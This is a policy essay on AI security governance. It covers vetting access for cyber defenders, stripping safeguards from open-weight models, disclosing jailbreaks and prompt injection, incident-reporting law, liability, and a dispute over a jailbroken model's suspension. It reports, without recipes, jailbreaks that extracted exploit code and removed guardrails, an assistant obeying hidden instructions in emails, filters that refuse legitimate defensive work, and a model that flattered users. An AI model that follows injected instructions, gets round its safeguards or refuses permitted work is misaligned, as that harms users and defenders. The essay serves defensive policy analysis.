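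Filters often can't distinguish a defender's requests from an intruder's, but a company can check a defender's identity and employer before giving her access. The public version can then refuse more requests. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These restrictions hinder defenders who lack approval. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them already faced high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic's wider filters on Fable 5 cause similar problems.

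Hugging Face ran into this problem during the July 2026 break-in. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison, it first tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted on their developers' servers. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". The company then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and worked out what had happened.

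One case can't show how often this happens, and Hugging Face is unusually good at running its own models. A small hospital under attack probably couldn't run its own. But the case shows why approval has to be quick or already in place, since a victim may have only hours to respond. A vetting programme should measure how long honest applicants wait and how many of them it turns away, as well as how many criminals it keeps out.

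Vetting can also fail to prevent misuse, because a criminal may steal an approved account or an employee may abuse one. The developer can then close the account but can't take back a working attack that the model has already written.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* describes tests of altered models by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, in May 2026. The Financial Times used a free tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to answer. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code to steal credit card details.

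The tool's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. These are his own figures, and the download count may include repeat downloads by the same person. Google replied that the technique is a known challenge for all open models and that it tests its models before release.

The tests show that the safeguards are easy to remove, but they don't measure how much the model adds to what people could already do without it. A fact about a poison may be in any toxicology textbook, and criminals could buy code for stealing card details before these models existed. The danger grows with the abilities of the underlying model. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite estimates that the best open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones.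 If that continues, restricting a dangerous ability to vetted defenders gives them a head start of a year at most.

Casper and colleagues use two of OpenAI's models to show why open-weight models are hard to recall. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Removing such a model from a website makes it harder to find, but existing copies keep working.

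The inability to withdraw a model can change whether releasing it is worthwhile. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of bringing a net benefit of $10 million a month for two years, and a 10% chance of causing a net loss of $100 million a month. If the developer can withdraw it after one bad month, the expected benefit is

$$0.9 \times \$240 \text{ million} - 0.1 \times \$100 \text{ million} = \$206 \text{ million}$$

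If nobody can withdraw it and the bad months continue for two years, the result is an expected loss:

$$0.9 \times \$240 \text{ million} - 0.1 \times \$2{,}400 \text{ million} = -\$24 \text{ million}$$

To match the closed release, the open one would have to produce about twice the benefit when things go well. It might, because more people can use and improve an open model. The harm might also shrink as defenders adapt. But the developer can't make up for misjudging the benefit or harm by promising to respond quickly.

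Developers have tried to make open-weight models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that attackers have less to extract. Casper and colleagues report that this can work for whole areas of science, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons, though one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. It works less well for shaping general tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear whether it can work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge.

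### The dispute over open weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July, makes the case for open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among its signatories, including Amazon, Nvidia and, later, OpenAI. The letter concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine.

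Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. A company that sells access to a closed model can restrict or end such research.

The letter also argues that open weights increase competition and let customers keep their data on their own machines. If a few closed models run most services, each is a single point of failure. But open weights reduce this danger only if people use different models. A thousand companies that download the same popular model share its weaknesses, and some may never install a repaired version. An attacker can also practise on his own copy for as long as he likes, with no developer to notice the failed attempts and ban him.

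Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that his company had never sought a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He agreed with much of the letter's argument about competition and customers' control. But he doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where someone might make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence takes years. He asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

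Both sides have money at stake. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services that people use with open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. They mainly disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more, and the answer may differ between fields. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours of learning about it, so giving defenders a capable model may prevent many attacks. Vaccinating people against a new virus takes much longer. A model that is good at finding software flaws could therefore be worth releasing openly even if one equally good at designing viruses is not.

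CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes a cybersecurity professor, Justin Cappos, who calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless". That is close to true against a determined attacker, who can remove them. They can still be useful to people who never alter their copy, such as a school that downloads a model for its pupils and wants it to refuse certain requests. Before an open release, a developer should therefore remove the safeguards from a copy of the model, measure what that copy can do, and publish the weights only if it would accept anyone having the altered version.

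Casper and colleagues also recommend giving partial access first, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. For example, the developer of a new model could run it on its own servers for six months, pay people to attack it, and then decide whether to release the weights. Researchers and small companies would have to wait for the weights, but the developer could still cancel the release if the tests went badly.

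## Telling others about known weaknesses

Some weaknesses remain at release however strictly a developer limits a model. The developer usually knows more about these weaknesses than the people they could hurt, so it owes those people information. But a user and a hospital that buys the model need different information, and attackers can learn what to try from a warning with too much detail.

### What each audience needs

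Users need to know what not to rely on the model for. For example, someone using a browser assistant needs to know that a stranger's email could make it spend her money, but she doesn't need to know the exact success rate of such attacks.

Deployers need detailed test results. A recruitment firm that buys a model to sort CVs should know how often a hidden command in a CV changed the ranking, what kinds of command the testers tried, and whether the result still holds after the latest update. The firm might have a person check the top candidates if 5% of the commands worked, but it should probably not let the model rank anyone if 60% did. An assurance that the model is "robust" doesn't help the firm choose. The firm also has to warn its applicants, because they have no contract with the developer and may not know that a model reads their CVs.

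Authorities need to hear about serious incidents, partly because they can compare reports from many companies. If the same hidden command costs ten banks a little money each, every bank may think the problem is minor. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) also expects incident reports to help authorities act in time and to make companies take responsibility for their products.

The public needs enough information to judge whether the developer should have released the model, including the worst thing testers made it do, what nobody tested, and why the developer went ahead. A system card can provide this, but a pedestrian who shares the road with a self-driving car is unlikely to read one. She depends on journalists, researchers and city officials to read it for her.

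### A warning people can use

Many products carry a notice that the model "may make mistakes". A user who reads this might double-check the price of a hotel, but she would have no reason to log the assistant out of her bank. A developer of the invented browser assistant could write this instead:

> Strangers can hide instructions in web pages and emails, and this assistant sometimes follows them. In our October tests, it followed about 1 in 100 hidden instructions. A stranger who succeeds could forward your emails or spend up to $200 a month of your money. Do not log the assistant in to your bank or your employer's systems. Before you approve a payment, check the recipient and the amount. If the assistant does something you didn't ask for, press Stop and tell us. We refund stolen payments, but we cannot recall a message once it is sent.

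This notice tells the user who might attack her, what she could lose and what to do about it. It belongs on the screen where she connects her email, because she can still decide not to connect it at that point.

The attack success rate is the part of a disclosure most likely to mislead. A rate of 1% means that one hidden instruction in 100 succeeds, not that one session in 100 is compromised, and most sessions contain no hidden instruction. If the developer publishes that rate in October and somebody finds an attack in November that works 20% of the time, the October figure becomes falsely reassuring, and the developer has to update it that day.

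A developer can test a notice by showing it to, say, 100 people and asking which accounts they would connect. If 70 would still connect their bank account, the notice has failed, and the developer should block bank connections instead of rewording the notice.

Her clients won't see the notice, so it could also ask her not to connect an inbox that holds other people's secrets.

### How coordinated disclosure works

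Often an outsider finds the weakness first. For ordinary software, researchers and companies have a procedure called coordinated disclosure:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the company that makes the software.
2. The company reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The two agree to keep the flaw secret for a limited time, often a few months, while the company repairs it.
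4. If other companies' products have the same flaw, the researcher or a coordinator tells them too.
5. The company releases the repair, and the researcher publishes the finding and gets the credit.
6. If the company does nothing, the researcher may publish anyway when the time is up.

Delaying publication protects users until they can install the repair, and the researcher's freedom to publish gives the company a reason to hurry. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2022 that these practices had developed over 40 years and had often shortened the time between finding and repairing a flaw. It also warned that weaknesses in machine learning are often fundamentally different.

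Unlike an ordinary software bug, a weakness in a model may have no complete fix. A developer can block the hidden command a researcher reports, but a reworded version may still work. If the researcher promises to stay silent until the problem is solved, she may never be able to disclose it. Confirming the report is also harder, because a model can refuse a jailbreak on one try and comply with it on the next. The researcher therefore has to report how many tries succeeded, and the developer has to repeat the test as many times.

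A single weakness can also affect many developers' models. If a jailbreak works on five developers' models, and each developer independently has a 90% chance of blocking it within three months, the chance that all five do so is only 59%. Telling more developers also makes a leak more likely. And if one of the models is open-weight, some people will keep running old copies whatever its developer does.

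Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier than publishing an ordinary software flaw. Once most users have installed a patch, the details of the old flaw are of little use to an attacker, but the idea behind a jailbreak may stay useful after the developer has blocked the original wording. Defenders can learn from the same details, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, so the lack of a complete fix is a poor excuse for ignoring a report.

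### A notice about every classifier

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a notice about gradient descent, the method most developers use to build neural networks. In gradient descent, a program adjusts a network little by little to reduce its errors. CERT/CC warned that an attacker who can interact with a classifier built this way can always fool it. In the cases it knew of, this took between a few seconds and several weeks of ordinary computing time.

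CERT/CC gave three examples of the possible harm. An attacker can make speech recognition transcribe any words he chooses, or wear special glasses that make face recognition misidentify him as a particular person. In 2019, researchers made a Tesla on Autopilot change lanes on a closed course by putting stickers on the road.

In its notice, CERT/CC said it knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended training and testing models on adversarial examples and surrounding them with other protections, but cautioned that even this training offers no guarantee.

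The standard form for software flaws didn't suit such a warning. CERT/CC notified no companies, because no particular product was at fault. The severity fields are blank and the score is 0, so a hurried reader could think the problem is harmless. Customers also couldn't easily tell whether the warning applied to products they had bought, since companies tend not to disclose which algorithms they use.

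The March 2020 notice is only partly successful as a model for later warnings. After it, a company that sold image classifiers could hardly claim that nobody had told the industry. But no company had to reply or meet a deadline.

In a follow-up to the notice, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, which security teams use to track individual software flaws. Deciding what should get a number is hard. If every adversarial example had one, the list would never end. A single number for gradient descent would cover nearly every product and wouldn't help a security team decide what to repair first. Numbering each attack against each version of a model seems more useful, because a deployer could then look up the version it runs.

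GCVE's *CWE-1039*, an entry in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general problem as a failure to detect or handle inputs altered to make a recognition system misidentify them. The entry gives engineers a common name for the weakness, but a hospital can't learn from it whether its own scanner is affected.

### When to publish, delay or withhold

Publishing a weakness at once lets people protect themselves and lets other developers check their own models, and criminals may know about it already. But a delay may allow the developer to repair the model first. Withholding the details permanently makes sense only if nobody can repair the weakness and an attack could be catastrophic.

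Let $A$ be the monthly loss while the method stays secret, $B$ the monthly loss if everyone knew it and nobody took precautions, and $w$ the share of $B$ that people would avoid once warned. Publishing the method now reduces the monthly loss if

$$(1-w)B < A$$

Suppose a few thieves use a hidden command to steal $1 million a month. Publishing the command would teach it to more thieves, which would raise the loss to $3 million if users did nothing, but it would also warn users, who could disconnect their accounts. Publishing would therefore lower the monthly loss to $600,000 if disconnecting prevented 80% of the $3 million, but raise it to $1.5 million if disconnecting prevented only half.

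This comparison covers a single month, but secrecy can last much longer. If the developer ignores a secret report for two years, thieves take $24 million. If the researcher instead publishes after three months, and the embarrassed developer repairs the model within another month, thieves take $4.5 million, even if warned users avoid only half of the loss. A fixed deadline can therefore be worth keeping even though publication increases theft at first.

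A warning about a weakness often doesn't need to include the method of attack. Users should know that an email can make an AI assistant send money, but they don't need a copy of the email. Even a general warning may encourage attackers to look for the method, but deciding whether to give one is much easier than deciding whether to publish the method.

Whatever else happens, the finder should immediately tell every developer who can repair the weakness. For everyone else, a reasonable rule depends on what attackers know and what a repair can achieve:

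| Situation | Warning to the people at risk | Details of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers already use it | At once | As soon as the details would help defenders more than new attackers |
| Attackers don't seem to know it, and the developer can repair it | With the repair, or earlier if people can protect themselves | After the repair, or on a fixed date if none arrives |
| Nobody can fully repair it, and the likely harm is theft or similar | At once, with advice on what to disconnect | After developers have had a few months to block the known versions |
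| Nobody can fully repair it, and it could help someone kill many people | Tell the public that the weakness exists, and brief governments | Keep them secret, and have an outsider review this every six months |

Developers could easily abuse the fourth row. A company has an interest in calling an embarrassing jailbreak too dangerous to discuss, and a researcher who wants attention may persuade herself that it is harmless. Neither should decide alone whether a method stays secret forever.

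### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Coordinated disclosure also requires someone to receive the report. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the leading developers' reporting rules and described their own attempts to use them. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher first has to be admitted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades her finding by criteria she can't see. Anthropic's agreement prohibits her from discussing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents. It is unclear whether she may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. These restrictions remove the freedom to publish, which gives companies a reason to fix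 flaws quickly in ordinary software.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relies instead on feedback buttons in its products, arguing that jailbreaks need long-term work by several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute that argument. When they tried the buttons, they could complain about a particular answer but not describe the technique that produced it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

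One unanswered email doesn't show how often companies ignore reports, and nobody seems to have counted. Gleave also has a stake, because FAR.AI, which he leads, tests models for many of these developers. But the companies' published rules, which anyone can check, support most of the complaint.

Anthropic has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it once they have settled the timing with the company, and report it to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened this channel because the American government had restricted the model over a reported jailbreak. If they are right, developers can run an open channel when they have enough reason to, and the secrecy around weapons research is partly a choice. Secrecy is easier to justify there because a leaked method could do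 more harm, but that doesn't explain why a researcher can't tell a second developer.

Researchers face legal risks as well. Anyone who tests whether a model will give harmful answers is probably breaking the developer's usage policy. Many software companies promise not to take action against researchers who follow certain rules. This promise, called a safe harbour, may not cover jailbreaks if the company has excluded them from its security programme. A useful safe harbour would state what a researcher may try, how she must store any dangerous output, and that the company won't sue her or close her account if she follows these rules. It still couldn't bind prosecutors or other companies, so complete protection would need a change in the law.

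Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to make four changes now:

- Narrow the non-disclosure agreements, so that they cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe a finding in general terms after the repair, and tell governments and other affected developers at any time.
- Publish the grading criteria, and let an independent expert hear appeals.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm.
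- Regularly share jailbreaks and defences with each other.

A longer-term proposal is to create an independent clearing house. It would receive reports, grade them, tell all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, and set a limited period of secrecy. It would also pay researchers from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish how long each developer takes to repair its models. These repair times would be especially useful to deployers, who currently have to take a developer's word that it responds quickly.

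In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process, but developers can still ignore the reports.

### What companies have to report

European and Californian laws now require some companies to report some failures to the authorities. These duties begin when harm has occurred or attackers have started to exploit a flaw. A developer who only knows that an attack would work usually doesn't have to report it.

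| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some developers |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident, in a product with digital elements | Early warning in 24 hours; full notice in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix for a flaw, or within a month for an incident | A national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
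| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case |

It is unclear whether anyone has to report incidents under the European Union's AI Act yet. *Article 73*, which sets out the duty, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk systems without mentioning Article 73. The law firm Steptoe thinks that duties the amendment doesn't address keep their old dates. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, listed incident reporting among the delayed duties, but it was writing before the final text. The postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so it is hard to see which companies the duty could apply to today. A company with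 a product in a sensitive field would still be wise to prepare.

Once the reporting duty applies, it should cover at least some attacks. The law firm Hunton notes that the Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications and sharp drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. If someone fooled a model into shutting off a city's water, the model's developer would have two days to report it. If the developer doesn't answer the deployer within 24 hours, the duty passes to the deployer, according to Freshfields, so a water company needs its own reporting plan. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights, so a doctor or patient would have to look to the medical-device rules for most injuries.

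Article 73 also requires a developer to inform the authorities before investigating an incident in a way that alters the system and could hide the cause. This need not prevent a quick repair, because the developer may send an incomplete report first and add the rest later. Keeping an exact copy of the fooled model and its logs would also help.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines that seem to apply to these models, including five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the July amendment, the AI Office receives the incident reports when a company builds a product on its own general-purpose model. Reports about a leading developer's browser agent would probably go to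 the AI Office if the agent counted as high-risk.

The Cyber Resilience Act has the shortest deadlines. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 and, as Jones Day (2026) notes, cover products that were already on sale. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the deadlines run from when the manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw, even if it learns this from a customer's complaint or a newspaper. The duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

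The Act fits software flaws better than easily fooled models. A browser with a built-in agent looks like a product with digital elements, but people may disagree about whether an agent that obeys a hidden command has a flaw in the legal sense or has just performed badly. The deadline for the final report also depends on a fix, since the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives it as 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available. If nobody can fully correct prompt injection, a developer might argue that the 14 days never start. It would be more sensible to treat each new filter or restriction as the corrective measure.

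The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers far fewer attacks. It applies only to models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, which leaves out a typical model for reading road signs. Under the law, a critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, a death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident.

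The developer of the invented browser assistant would probably never have to report the thefts from its users under SB 53. At $40 million a month, losses would take more than two years to reach $1 billion, and 20,000 thefts a month may not count as one incident. The law also excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, which is a legal version of the baseline argument. Developers may report less serious cases voluntarily, and members of the public can report critical incidents.

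The public will learn little from these reports. Californians can't obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). They go to legislators and the governor, possibly without details that companies call trade secrets, and the state will publish its first summary in 2027. There is a good reason for some of this secrecy. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (cyberresilienceact.eu) points out that the European reporting platform will contain a current list of dangerous, unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to attackers. European authorities can delay passing a report on to other countries in exceptional cases. An aggregate figure, such as the number of people harmed by hidden commands each quarter, would inform the public without helping attackers.

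One new European rule makes a reported jailbreak matter legally before anyone proves harm. From 2 December 2026, companies may not market an AI system that can foreseeably produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has reasonable safeguards. According to the regulation's introduction, the company should take reasonable corrective measures when someone reports a way round those safeguards. A developer that ignores such a report takes a legal risk it would not yet face for most other jailbreaks.

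### Liability for a weakness the maker knew about

Reporting rules are meant to keep the authorities informed, while product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from the product's maker. A product can be defective because of its design or because the maker failed to warn people about a danger it knew or should have known about. American product law is mostly state law, so the details vary, but courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

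Warning people about a danger doesn't excuse leaving it in place when a reasonable design would remove it. If a cheap guard would keep fingers away from a saw, a "keep fingers away" label is not an adequate substitute, because people get tired, forget the label or never see it, and the guard protects them anyway. A label makes more sense for the danger that remains after the guard is on, since the saw still has to cut.

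The browser assistant's $50 spending cap is like the guard. It would cut a monthly loss of $40 million to $1 million. Suppose the cap costs users $2 million a month in inconvenience, and the best possible warning would prevent a quarter of the thefts. The warning would then save $10 million a month, and the cap would save $37 million after its cost. A developer who chose the warning alone would have a weak defence, however clear the warning was. The case against relying on a warning is even stronger for the pedestrian. If checking each road sign against a stored map would have saved her at little cost, a warning in the car's manual would not justify omitting the check, because she would never have read it.

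The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates these rules for products marketed after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It treats a developer of software, including AI, as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance notes. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A developer that leaves out a required protection against attack will therefore find it hard to argue that its product was safe. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years in exceptional cases.

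The directive mainly covers harm such as injury and damaged property, so it should help an injured pedestrian more than someone whose AI assistant sent her savings to a thief. The person who lost her savings may have to rely on her contract or her bank.

Liability can also discourage honesty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting a risk because the record could later help a victim prove negligence. For the same reason, it may prefer not to acknowledge a researcher's email. Limiting liability would make developers less reluctant to document or acknowledge risks, but it would also weaken their incentive to make models safer. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would limit liability for mass harm from advanced models, but withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic opposed the bill.

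It would be better if ignoring a report of a weakness left a company worse off than answering it. If a court treats an unanswered report as proof that the company knew, the company gains nothing by ignoring it. The Cyber Resilience Act already works somewhat like this, since a complaint starts a deadline whether or not the manufacturer welcomes it. A company also has less to gain from keeping no record of weaknesses where the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, as under the European directive.

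### Claims of reliability

Some companies do worse than stay silent by overstating how reliable their product is. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, took action against Evolv Technologies, which makes AI-powered security scanners for schools and other buildings. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners detected all weapons, ignored harmless items such as laptops, and cut staffing costs by 70%. One scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used in a school stabbing.

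Evolv agreed to a proposed order that would prohibit unsupported claims about detecting weapons and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) described the claims as false and unsubstantiated. The word "unsubstantiated" matters for developers of easily fooled models, because a company can get into trouble for a claim that nobody has disproved if it lacked good evidence when it made the claim.

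Hardly any evidence could support a claim that a scanner detects all weapons, because it could catch every weapon in a test and still miss one later. A student who wants to bring a knife into school will also choose where to hide it, so a test with knives in ordinary bags is weak evidence that the scanner would catch him. Similarly, if a developer advertises that its browser agent "blocks 99.7% of prompt injections" without stating whose attacks it blocked, readers can't tell whether the figure applies to attackers who design their attacks to get past it.

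SB 53 also forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Exaggerated claims about a shopping assistant are left to general consumer law. Neither rule requires a perfect product. A company could lawfully tell a school that its scanner misses one knife in ten, and the school could then decide whether to keep a guard at the door.

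## Repairing, restricting or withdrawing a released model

When someone finds a way to fool a released model, the developer can block that one technique, widen its filters, remove some of the model's capabilities, let fewer people use it or withdraw it. Anthropic took several of these steps with Claude Fable 5 within three weeks in June 2026, partly by choice and partly under a government order.

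### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company called the strongest in the world at cybersecurity and gave only to a small group of defenders. Fable 5 adds filters that send requests about cyberattacks, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone could use them widely.

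Outsiders in a bounty programme had spent more than 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI had made progress towards one in a short trial. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, reports that AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic therefore released the model knowing that skilled attackers would probably break it eventually.

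Researchers at Amazon then got past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly took its concerns to senior officials on 11 June. The press reports summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* conflict on what happened next. Officials said they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company got 90 minutes and no explanation of the threat.

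On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks examining the report. On 26 June the government let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with the new filter, which blocks the reported technique but also refuses harmless requests more often.

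### What each side could show

The government had a serious reason to worry. Anthropic had kept the underlying model from the public until it had stronger safeguards, so anyone who got around them might have gained the abilities Anthropic had held back. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if the safeguards are easy to jailbreak, the risk could be large enough that it would prompt intervention in any other technology. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the order cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Officials who suspect such use can't reasonably wait for an attack before acting.

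But the government explained very little. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and had not needed a review by other departments (S&P Global (2026)). When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found even the original safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true if CAISI changed its assessment after more testing, but they are hard to reconcile, and the public can't check either.

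The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects that the department used the power without published criteria or notice, and against only one company. The Trump administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which makes the choice of target look worse. Export-control experts told Reuters that people usually access such models remotely, which the export rules don't cover.

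Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak added nothing to what other models could already do. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tried could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. These results are good evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not dangerous, but weaker evidence about what someone else could have obtained with the same technique, because strong and weak models can both find easy flaws. A more informative test would use the technique on targets too hard for the weaker models. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe such a test.

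Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report because Anthropic showed it to her. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she calls the behaviour ordinary defensive work that no developer could remove without making the model worse for defenders. Her opinion carries some weight because she has long experience of software flaws and advises the Commerce Department, although Anthropic chose her. More than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the controls, but she says her colleagues had not read the report. In their letter, quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argue that models like Mythos are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which supports Anthropic's case against the order but contradicts its advertising.

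Much of the story rests on interested or unnamed sources:

| Claim | Who has attested it |
|---|---|
| Weaker models could do what Fable 5 did for Amazon | Anthropic, from its own tests; Moussouris agrees that other leading models would find the same flaws |
| The new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic alone |
| CAISI found the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic alone |
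| The government approved Fable 5 before its release | An unnamed person close to Anthropic |
| Officials first asked Anthropic to pause, without success | Unnamed officials; Anthropic says they never genuinely sought its cooperation |
| A group linked to China may have used the same technique | Unnamed officials; Anthropic says they never raised this with it |

William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, describes the government's dilemma in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Weak controls let hostile states get the technology, but excessive controls deprive American companies of the sales that pay for their next products and lead foreign customers to other suppliers. He expected Anthropic to get the model restored by adding safeguards, as it did, but he thinks technology companies delude themselves if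 they believe a permanent fix is possible. His column offers little help with the particular decision, since he finds no clearly better choice than to keep innovating faster than competitors.

CNAS takes a more practical view, blaming the lack of a settled procedure for judging a jailbreak. It proposes that the government reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models and respond in proportion to the danger. If officials had done this before 12 June, they would at least have known whether Anthropic was right about the weaker models.

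### Blocking a technique or widening the filter

Blocking one technique makes sense when testers have reproduced it and it helps attackers little, or when it works only in a particular form. Few honest users notice such a repair, but an attacker may get past it by changing the wording. Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies to the technique in Amazon's report, not to unreported ones.

If many variants of an attack work, the developer has to widen the filter, which then blocks more harmless requests. Suppose a model receives a million coding requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A wider filter stops 99 attacks but also blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. If each blocked request costs an honest user $5, the filter costs users about $50,000 a day. It is worthwhile only if the average attack it stops would have done more than about $500 of harm beyond what the attacker could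 do with other tools.

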